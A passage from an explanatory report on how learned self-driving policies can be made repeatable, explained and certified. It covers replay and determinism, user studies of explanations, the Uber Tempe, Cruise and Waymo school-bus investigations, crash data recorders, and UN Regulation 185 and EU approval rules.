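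exida proposes to leave the driving algorithm unexplained and to explain the safety argument instead. Its engineers model the traffic situation, such as another vehicle cutting in, with a network of probabilities whose parts an assessor can check, and simulate it many times. This could reduce the number of hours needed, but the result is only as good as the probabilities. exida based them on experience, because carmakers had not released their fleet data. Even with a driving system free of faults, the model met the safety target only when exida restricted the traffic conditions.

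### Remedies and their costs

Fixing the random seed takes almost no effort, and it is necessary for an exact replay of a VLA such as *Alpamayo-R1*, which starts each path from random noise. To reproduce the late stop, the engineer needs the noise from that evening. But one seed produces only one of the paths the car might have taken, so she needs many different samples of noise to find out how often the car would stop late in the same scene.

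Deterministic kernels can be slower. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) compared two versions of a small network that processes graphs. On an H100, the deterministic version took 3.92 milliseconds per input and the ordinary one 2.17. Training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. All of the variation between runs came from a single operation, so other networks may slow down more or less. Speed also depends on the chip. The same network took 0.066 milliseconds on a processor made by Groq, where it ran only in a deterministic version.

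Setting a software option for determinism may not be enough to make a network's outputs repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) warns that the options in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common toolkits for neural networks, cover only some operations. The engineer has to check repeatability by running the same input several times and comparing the outputs bit by bit.

Variation between builds is easier to prevent. In their second paper, Shafi and colleagues saved TensorRT's choice of kernels and reused it in later builds, which removed all the disagreements. They also tested two open-source compilers, AutoTVM and AutoScheduler, which check each optimised step against the original calculation. Three builds with either compiler always gave the same labels, but accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points lower than with TensorRT, and a build took about 7 to 10 times as long. A developer can also keep the finished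 engine and reuse it as long as the car's chip stays the same.

Crash investigators can replay a decision years later only if the car or its developer has kept the weights, the engine, the software versions, the camera images, the speed and navigation inputs, the noise, and a working chip of the same model. The images take up the most space, but storing them as compressed video would change the pixels, so the replay would start from a different input.

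After retraining, developers can run regression tests, which put every new version through a fixed set of scenarios. These tests can reveal what has changed, although they don't make training repeatable. With 10,000 scenarios and ten runs of each, every version requires 100,000 simulations. A developer who keeps correcting failures on the same set will end up with a policy that does better on those scenarios than on others, so the assessor should keep some of her own that the developer has never seen. How large a change requires a new assessment is a matter for the rules on software updates.

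### Replaying a decision without understanding it

Suppose the developer has taken all these precautions, and the late stop replays exactly. Each replay gives the engineer the same numbers and the same weights, which she can't interpret. She can confirm that this version brakes a second late on this input, but she can't tell whether it braked only in response to the brake lights, or whether it would brake late for another pedestrian.

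An exact replay gives the assessor a reliable baseline for tests with edited scenes. She can also test how close the network was to a different decision by running several builds of it on the same recording. If ten builds brake at ten noticeably different moments, the network was nearly tied between braking and not braking, and rounding accounts for part of the delay. A full explanation would then have to include why the network was so close to a tie with a pedestrian on the road.

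An engineer can understand a decision without repeating it exactly. Suppose noise makes every run different, but the car brakes in all of 200 runs that show only the brake lights and in none of 200 that show only the pedestrian. The engineer then knows that the car was responding to the brake lights in that scene.

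## Studies of experts and observers who use explanations

Even a faithful explanation of the late stop is of little use if the assessor draws the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers have interviewed experts about how useful explanations are and tested members of the public with videos and driving simulators. Only a few have planted a fault in a network and counted how many people found it, although this kind of test is closest to an assessor's job.

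### Interviews with experts

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI and certification between January and March 2024. They asked what explanation methods can and cannot contribute to developing and certifying safe AI systems. They published ratings of each person's expertise but no job titles, so it is unclear whether any of them worked for a technical service. The interviews covered AI in general, not cars specifically.

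The experts found the methods useful in development, where they can reveal biases and other failures. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber add in *AI Certification* that explanations worked well for communication between experts, but less well when the relationships in the data were unknown or too complex. This limit probably applies to driving images, since nobody has a list of the correct relationships between pixels and braking to check a heat map against.

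The experts expected much less from the methods in certification. A later version of *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* explains that certification relies on comprehensive and correct information about a system. An explanation may expose one bias without showing whether there are others. The experts also said that the quality of an explanation is difficult or impossible to judge objectively, and that they lacked guidance on when to use which method. They had more hope for formal verification, which can give guarantees about a system's properties, and for designs whose decisions are transparent from the start.

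Fresz and colleagues conclude that certification will depend mainly on analyzing how the developer built the system. They draw on earlier work with German companies in the automotive, finance and food industries. Many of these companies treated a 160-page assessment catalogue as the de facto standard but wanted specific tools and clear performance thresholds.

These are opinions about what explanations can do, not observations of certifiers using them. They are still some evidence, because experts in explanation methods have little reason to understate the methods' value.

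In a more recent study that concerns vehicles directly, *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), researchers asked people with at least two years' experience of machine-learning projects to think aloud while working on a case from Daimler Truck. The case was Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance function required by European rules. Participants worked out and wrote down what such a system should be able to explain, then checked the result. The researchers plan to turn the findings into a method and discuss it with practitioners. The method may improve the explanations that developers provide, but the study doesn't test whether an assessor can use them to find a fault. None of these studies observed a technical service at work.

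### What people ask an automated car

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 licensed drivers six half-minute videos filmed through a windscreen. Two showed uneventful driving, two near-crashes and two crashes. The participants were told that the car was driving itself. They could type questions to it, and a hidden researcher wrote the answers.

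They asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups:

- Repairing trust after an incident (23.9%), such as whether anyone was hurt or whether the car could have avoided the crash.
- What the car can do and how it works (23.3%).
- Diagnosing an event or checking a guess about it (18.5%), such as whether rain had affected the brakes.
- Challenging a decision (18.5%). One participant asked, "What took so long for you to stop", after a car nearly hit the vehicle ahead.
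- The car's surroundings and condition (15.5%), such as whether the light was green.

An assessor can answer many of these questions from a log, without an explanation of how the network reached its decision. The question about the slow stop does need such an explanation, and an assessor would ask almost the same question about the pedestrian at dusk. People seldom asked explicitly what the car would have done in other circumstances, although that is often the best way to find the cause.

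In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues assigned 83 people to four groups. After each video of a crash or near-crash, one group got no explanation, one read an account, one could question a chatbot, and one could do both. Everyone then took a quiz about what had happened.

| Explanation | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.74 |
| Chatbot only | 58.33 |
| Written account only | 65.07 |
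| Written account and chatbot | 65.07 |

The written account clearly helped, but the chatbot alone did not. Only 42% of the questions in the chatbot-only group were about the events in the video. The chatbot answered about 95% of those correctly, but only 61% of the others.

However, the videos showed human drivers. The researchers produced the written accounts by rewriting expert annotators' notes as if the car were speaking, and they based the quiz on the same notes. The higher scores therefore show that people understood and remembered a correct account of the events. The study could not test whether an explanation faithfully describes a driving network's decisions, because it involved no such network. People might remember a VLA's written reason just as easily if it were false.

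The participants also took a quiz about automated vehicles in general, and all of them wrongly answered that such vehicles can't recognise a stopped vehicle ahead. They had just watched six crashes and near-crashes, which may have made them too pessimistic. Accurate accounts of individual incidents evidently didn't correct this general belief.

### "Why" and "why not"

The form of an explanation can also affect how much people learn from it. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, reports a study with 101 participants that compared several forms. For the late stop, they might read:

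- What: "The car is braking."
- Why: "The car is braking because a pedestrian is crossing."
- Why not: "The car is not driving on because a pedestrian is crossing."
- What if: "If no pedestrian were crossing, the car would drive on."

In *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze report that the group given "why not" explanations did best on a quiz of understanding in every type of driving event except near misses. The form of explanation mattered most in collisions and emergencies. The "why not" group was also the only one that made more positive comments about trust after the experiment than before.

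Omeiza designed these explanations for passengers. He expects that explanations could also help accident investigators, but only if they are comprehensive and guaranteed to be correct and faithful.

### False explanations of safe driving

An explanation can also change how safe people feel even when the driving is equally safe. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this in *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three rides in varying order, each lasting about four to five and a half minutes, while the car announced what it detected and the reasons for its actions.

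On one ride, the announcements were vague, with traffic lights called "traffic signs", pedestrians called "road users", and cars and bicycles both called "vehicles". The announcements on the other two rides were specific. One ride had a single error in 22 announcements, a car called a van. The other had 12 wrong announcements out of 24, including a pedestrian called a cyclist and a green light described as switched off. The researchers added these errors without changing the driving, and the car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on all three rides.

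| Average per participant | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Presses of a "confused, anxious or unsafe" button | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt less safe and more anxious on the ride with many errors than on the ride with one. Omeiza and colleagues also state in their summary that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but they found no significant difference in perceived safety between the ride with vague explanations and either of the other two.

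The errors did not affect these rides or put anyone in more danger, so whether the loss of confidence was justified depends on whether people were judging the rides or the system. An assessor would want to know that a system confused pedestrians with cyclists, because on another street the confusion could affect the driving. An announcement that mentioned only "road users" would hide it. Specific explanations give an assessor details to check, although they can also make passengers more anxious.

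The errors in this experiment were also easy to notice, because anyone who looked at the road could see that the "cyclist" was on foot. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) covers a case closer to the assessor's problem. According to the thesis *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), one group in that study heard accurate explanations, another heard the right action with the wrong reason, and a third heard the wrong action and the wrong reason. The study measured comfort, reliance, satisfaction and confidence in the driving.

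An observer inside the car cannot detect some false explanations, even with good eyesight and long driving experience. If the car brakes because of brake lights ahead but its explanation cites a pedestrian who is also in view, everything the observer sees is consistent with the false explanation.

### Finding a planted fault

In the experiment by Zemni and colleagues, counterfactual images helped people notice a fault planted in an image classifier, but 7 of the 20 people who saw the images still missed it. With so few people, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Suppose an assessor thinks a network is 50% likely to have this kind of fault, and she would find it 65% of the time and never report one that isn't there. If she finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls only to 26% (0.175 / 0.675). This is one way to understand the interviewed experts' view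 that explanations help find faults but can't establish that a model is safe.

The assumption that she never raises a false alarm is generous. Everyone in the experiment examined a faulty network, so the result doesn't show how often people would suspect a sound one. The network also classified single images rather than driving. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with professional assessors and a complete driving policy, so the nearest evidence on several questions comes from other fields.

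One such question is whether people who think they have found a fault are right. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) reports a test with 24 people who had a background in AI, using models that made decisions about individuals. One model was biased against women, but the changes needed to reverse an unfavourable decision were harder for men. The participants had to judge whether these changes were biased. With AReS, an older explanation method, seven of eight people said they were, but none described the bias correctly. Counting only how many people reported a bias would therefore have made AReS look good. People were more successful with *GLOBE-CE*'s own method.

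An explanation can help people change a model's output without helping them predict it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment in which 173 people guessed how models would classify written reviews, then edited the reviews to make the models less confident. None of the explanations helped people guess the classification, but a list of word weights for a simple model and an explanation of a larger model's overall behaviour did help them reduce the model's confidence. An assessor might likewise learn how to make a car brake later without being able to predict when it will brake on the road.

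People's preferences are also a poor basis for choosing explanations that reveal faults. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), several hundred people, most of them licensed drivers, rated explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour written by other participants. They preferred explanations that gave a purpose, such as "to let the pedestrian cross", to counterfactual ones. But a stated purpose can be plausible without reflecting how the car made its decision, and Zemni and colleagues' counterfactual images did help people find the planted fault. The two studies used different materials, so they can't show which format is better for assessors.

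Studies that measure trust have a similar problem. A good explanation should reduce the assessor's trust in a policy that has a dangerous fault. Researchers who study only a car that drives well tend to count any increase in trust as a success, and they can't tell whether the same explanation would also increase trust in a dangerous car.

A better experiment would include both sound and faulty systems. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes such a design, in which people who were not experts in machine learning saw 20 explanations of a normal and a flawed agent in random order. They also said which objects each agent paid attention to. In the study plan in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), people identify both the features that an image network uses and those it does not, which lets researchers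 count false alarms as well as missed faults.

For driving, researchers could use policy A, which brakes for either a pedestrian or a brake light, and policy B, which brakes only when both are present. They could give assessors different explanations and ask whether each car will brake for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead. Assessors given only the identical SHAP scores would have to guess, while those given the results of all four edited scenes could find the right answer. The experiment would measure how many of them did.

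## Crash investigations that reconstructed a decision

Crash investigators explain the decisions of real cars, and some publish how they did it. In two well-documented American cases, they reconstructed a car's behaviour to within a fraction of a second, working mostly from the car's log. Neither published account relies on heat maps, counterfactual images or any other explanation method from the research literature.

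### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

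The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its modular software gave each object a label, predicted the object's path, and then planned the car's own path. This is what it logged about the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
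| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it couldn't tell that she was moving across the road. When a label lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would follow her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software did not by default predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed motion, and only while the label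 stayed the same.

At 1.5 seconds before impact the car planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. The software now treated the situation as an emergency, because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed the car to withhold braking for one second in an emergency, to avoid violent stops for false alarms. The operator got no alert during that second. When it ended, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 63 km/h.

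A rough estimate from the logged speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved fairly little. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had braked at once but kept to both limits, it would still have hit her at about 50 to 55 km/h, because the braking would have built up slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 35 km/h.

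The log also shows that the car slowed from 72 to 65 km/h before the alarm because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. Without the log, an investigator could mistake this slowing for a response to the pedestrian.

NTSB investigators could give this account because Uber's engineers had defined the label, the predicted path and the emergency state as separate quantities, with written rules connecting them. Uber supplied data for the whole 39-minute drive on public roads and, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, provided a playback of the sensor data at the investigators' request. A playback displays recorded values without running the driving software again.

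The account is much weaker on why the labels were wrong. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalking, but it also states that the software could identify pedestrians and only failed to predict that they would cross there. That explains the bad predictions better than it explains why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The bicycle or the darkness may have caused the error. The log can't show which, although rerunning the software with the bicycle removed from the sensor data might have.

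Volvo used simulation to answer a different question, whether its own emergency brake would have prevented the crash. Uber had disabled that brake during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brake prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. A closed-course test supported the result: a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

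Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, six months after it happened. The new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that the changes worked together in this scene, but it does not show which of them were necessary, and Uber was testing its own software.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one contributing factor, and this finding hardly depends on the details of the classifier. Uber could have foreseen the situation without understanding any of the car's individual decisions, because operators regularly encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

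### San Francisco, October 2023

The second case involves a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about six metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired.

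Exponent analyzed the first impact and the dragging separately. For the first impact, it calculated from stopping distances that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand to avoid the pedestrian, which was just when she landed in its lane. The car sent the command 0.25 seconds before impact. Braking between those two times would have softened the impact, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

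A combination of two errors led the car to drag the woman. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the point of impact from the tracked position of the object just before contact. The woman was lying on the ground, and the lidar sensors used for this estimate detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the crash as a side collision. It was designed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision.

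The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second and set off again, reaching 12 km/h. It finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera had shown the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them.

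Exponent calls the software's mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but by its own account the car moved off only because both errors occurred. If the software had recognised a frontal collision, or if the map had been right, the car should have stayed where it was. As with policy B, an explanation that includes only one of the two conditions is true but incomplete.

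Exponent could also rule out the loss of the woman's classification as the reason the car dragged her. Shortly before the impact, the software had stopped classifying her as a person. This made no difference to its response, because the rules for responding to a collision treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. An investigator can establish this by reading the rule, without running any tests.

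As in Tempe, the account gives little detail about the learned software. Cruise used a neural network to predict how road users would move. When the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software did not predict that either would enter its lane, and Exponent found that it had not accounted for a collision between them. The published analysis doesn't explain this in terms of the network's training or internal state.

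The analysts viewed the recorded data frame by frame in Cruise's visualisation tool and interviewed its engineers. The public version of their report describes no rerun of the driving software, but long passages are blacked out. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis of the crash on the same published report, so he did not independently examine the data.

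Regulators depended on Cruise even for the basic facts. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but didn't point out the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. California's motor vehicle department later suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

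Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, closed its inquiry with a note titled *ODI Resume* (2025). The note quotes Cruise's statement that an updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but cites no test to support it. NHTSA also analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, including five collisions. Such a count is a better guide to how often the cars endangered pedestrians than even a perfect explanation of one crash.

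Cruise had checked an earlier repair in much the same way. In a crash with an articulated bus, its car had braked late because it relied on the predicted motion of the bus's front section, which it could no longer see, instead of the actual motion of the rear. According to The Robot Report, the company found this cause, tested an update and installed it across the fleet within two days. The evidence that the problem wouldn't recur came from the company's own tests and simulations.

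### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's software is more fully learned, by the company's description, because its parts exchange learned embeddings as well as lists of objects. Two federal agencies, NHTSA since October 2025 and the NTSB since January 2026, have been investigating why the company's driverless taxis pass school buses that have stopped for children.

NHTSA opened its inquiry with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a media report of such an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. More incidents followed in Austin, Texas, where Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times before the company recalled its software in December, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that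 none of the incidents involved a collision and that Waymo's chief safety officer maintains the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers.

On 12 January 2026, after the recall, another Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students. The evidence includes video, and Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that the car was allowed to pass because of an error in remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps the car with difficult situations. Its headline is too strong, since NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) labels its information preliminary and subject to change.

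A mistake by the remote assistant would explain only part of the decision. It wouldn't show what the car would have done without help, or whether the car should have accepted an answer that conflicted with its own camera images. An engineer could test this by replaying the recording with the assistant's answer reversed or removed, if the log contains the messages between the car and the assistant. The cause of this pass may also be unrelated to the causes of the others.

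The most informative public check of the repair so far has been further driving. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one more pass on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, considers the recall an incomplete fix and expects the final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months. I think he is right that the fix is incomplete if it was meant to stop the cars from passing buses. The January incident is weaker evidence against the new software itself, because a person may have overridden it.

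### What data recorders keep

Uber and Cruise had far more data than the law required, because both were developing their systems and recorded their drives in detail. An investigator of an ordinary car may have only the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. Part 563 of the US federal vehicle regulations sets the rules for these recorders, covering speed, accelerator and brake use, the change in speed during the crash, seat belts and airbags. The rules had required data for the five seconds before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a requirement for 20 seconds, with ten readings a second.

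UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), mainly to show whether the system or the driver was in control. The DSSAD stores an entry when, for example, somebody switches the system on or off, the system signals the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends, or a serious failure occurs. Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason. The software version must also be identifiable.

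For the Tempe crash, these two devices would have shown that the automated system was on, that the car slowed slightly, and that the operator grabbed the wheel just before the impact. They would not have shown the changing labels the system gave the pedestrian or the paths it predicted for her, and an investigator might well have taken the slowing for a late reaction to her. The one-second delay in braking could have fallen between two DSSAD entries.

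Simple recorders are still useful for checking the developer's data. The Volvo's standard modules stored 8 to 15 seconds of data, depending on the module, and NTSB investigators used them to confirm the speeds and other motion data in Uber's log.

Neither rule requires developers to keep the camera images, the network's weights or the other records needed to replay a decision exactly. A developer may keep them anyway, but the investigator then depends on what the developer kept and is willing to share.

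### If an end-to-end policy had been driving

If an end-to-end policy had driven the car in Tempe and logged the sensor data and planned path but no labels or predictions, investigators would have seen that the path ran straight until about a second before the impact. They would not have had the actual log's record of the system changing the pedestrian's label from vehicle to bicycle and back.

If the developer had kept everything needed for a replay, they could run the policy again on altered recordings:

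- without the bicycle, to find out whether it delayed the braking;
- with the woman on a marked crosswalk, or in better light;
- with her earlier positions changed but the latest frames left alone, to find out whether the policy uses her past movement at all.

If the policy braked three seconds earlier in a replay of the Tempe log with the bicycle removed, investigators would learn that the bicycle had affected its braking, which the original log does not show. They would have to remove the bicycle consistently from the camera, radar and lidar data, which is harder than editing a photograph. A replay also can't show how the encounter would have ended, so someone would have to simulate that, using assumptions like Volvo's about how the pedestrian would walk.

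The replay would also not show how the policy went wrong. It might have failed to detect her, or detected her and expected her to stop. A probe for pedestrians could provide evidence for one of these explanations but not establish which is right. Uber's engineers found and changed the rule in their software that discarded her earlier positions. A network has no such rule, so the developer would have to retrain it with more scenes of people pushing bicycles, and then test whether the new version has become worse at something else.

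Ruling out causes would also take more work with a learned response. Exponent needed only one rule to dismiss the lost label as a cause in the Cruise crash. Without such a rule, investigators would have to alter the recording in many ways and could never be sure they had tried the one that mattered. They could, however, remove the woman's legs from the side camera's images and see whether the policy still planned to pull over. If the plan stayed the same, the visible legs had not affected it in that scene.

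Some decisions would be no harder to reconstruct with a learned policy. Uber's one-second delay and Cruise's choice between an emergency stop and pulling over were explicit rules about what to do in or after an emergency. A developer can keep such rules around a learned policy and log each time one blocks or replaces the policy's plan.

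## What approval rules ask for

The investigators in Tempe and San Francisco depended on what Uber and Cruise had recorded and were willing to share. An approval authority has more power, because it can withhold the certificate until the developer supplies the required evidence. The newest rules require an audited organisation, a safety case, credible tests, and reports on how the car performs after release. Governments and carmakers are still arguing about whether developers should have to supply anything more if their cars rely on a neural network.

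### Two UN rules on automated driving

WP.29, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online catalogue of vehicle regulations. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. Its companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

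Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that driver assistance remains outside their scope, so they don't cover systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which a human must supervise.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, although WP.29 had voted for it. The United Nations (2026) notified the 1958 agreement's members of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of the notice. No objection appears to have become public. A country that objects does not have to apply the regulation even if it passes. No authority can issue an approval under the regulation until it takes effect, so nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will read its requirements.

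GTR 26 is not directly binding. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't. In January, China's delegate told a UN working party that China was basing a national rule on the draft and that the rule would have more detailed provisions.

NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the revision, including ones on the safety case, testing methods, and data capture and reporting. None of the chapter titles mentions AI, explanations or repeatable decisions.

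### What a developer has to show

Japan's delegate, who co-chairs the group that drafted the UN rules, told WP.29 in March 2026 that, unlike traditional vehicle regulations, the rules rely more on the developer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026).

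A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company finds and controls risks. Paragraph 8.1.6.1 of Regulation No. 185 concerns the audit of these procedures. GlobalAutoRegs summarises what the assessor verifies under three of its points:

- (a) The company has practices for reacting to risks and for anticipating them.
- (c) Its risk management includes risks from third parties.
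- (d) Its risk management covers the system's entire life cycle.

Point (c) could matter for a VLA built on another company's language model, because the carmaker may not know what data that model was trained on. The audit can establish that someone at the carmaker is responsible for this risk, but it does not show how the resulting driving policy will respond to a pedestrian at dusk, for example.

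Inside Global Tech reports that the safety case has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. For the late stop, the developer would have to argue that the car brakes for pedestrians in poor light at least as well as such a driver would. Test results alone might support that claim, but an explanation becomes important if the developer wants to extend the results to untested scenes. If most of its dusk tests included a braking car ahead, the developer would have to show that the policy responds to the pedestrian rather than the brake lights before claiming that the results also hold on a street with no car ahead. An assessor could then reasonably ask for the four edited versions of the scene.

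Developers have to test in simulation, on a track and on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Test environments, including virtual ones, must also meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). These criteria are the closest the rules come to requiring reproducibility. A developer who ran each scenario only once, in a simulator whose results vary between runs as much as CARLA's do, would have trouble defending the results as credible, even if the regulation doesn't explicitly require repeated runs.

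Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences after release. Which problems must be reported is still under discussion. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes them as deviations, degradations or performance limitations that affect the system's ability to drive under the conditions it was designed for. It also refers to events "beyond expected variability". To identify such events, a developer needs to run the policy repeatedly and measure how much its behaviour normally varies.

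The same proposal would delete a reference to identified reductions in safety margins. That reference would have fitted the late stop well, since the car stopped very close to the pedestrian without touching them.

The European Commission has studied simple warning measures for this kind of monitoring. It tested how well two of them distinguish crashes from normal driving, using American driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs gives an area under the curve of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for the time to collision. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance measure would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Such measures can alert an authority to a pattern of late stops without any insight into the network, but they can't show what the stops have in common inside it.

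None of the public summaries of these rules mentions a duty to explain an individual decision or make it repeatable. Assessors will also find the text hard to apply. Sections 6 and 7 of Regulation No. 185 contain requirements, and section 8 describes how to assess them (sections 4 to 6 in GTR 26). In a September 2026 paper, Britain identified requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement, and asked whether section 8 should be kept, changed or removed.

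A guidance document is meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently. WP.29 received a version for its session of 16 to 20 November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document covers the evidence a developer can offer for each requirement, including how to structure a safety case and approach test environments.

### The European Union's own regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities in the EU approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. According to Recital 5, these systems are too complex to approve on performance requirements and tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life.

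The recital calls for proof about risk, though a developer could read it as a duty to document how the network reaches its decisions. A large set of tests with pedestrians at dusk might supply that proof, but a heat map of the late stop would not.

Some of the regulation's terms were new to both carmakers and authorities, so the Commission began work on an official interpretation in 2022. Its Joint Research Centre published the first document in early 2024 and an addendum, partly about the safety management system, in early 2025. The interpretation is meant to help authorities in different member states apply the regulation consistently, since a developer could otherwise choose the least demanding authority.

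The EU's AI Act affects cars only indirectly. Article 2(2) exempts products from most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI if they are covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include those on vehicle type approval. Article 109 instead adds a paragraph to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the general vehicle safety law on which 2022/1426 is based. The paragraph requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for automated vehicles that use AI as a safety component.

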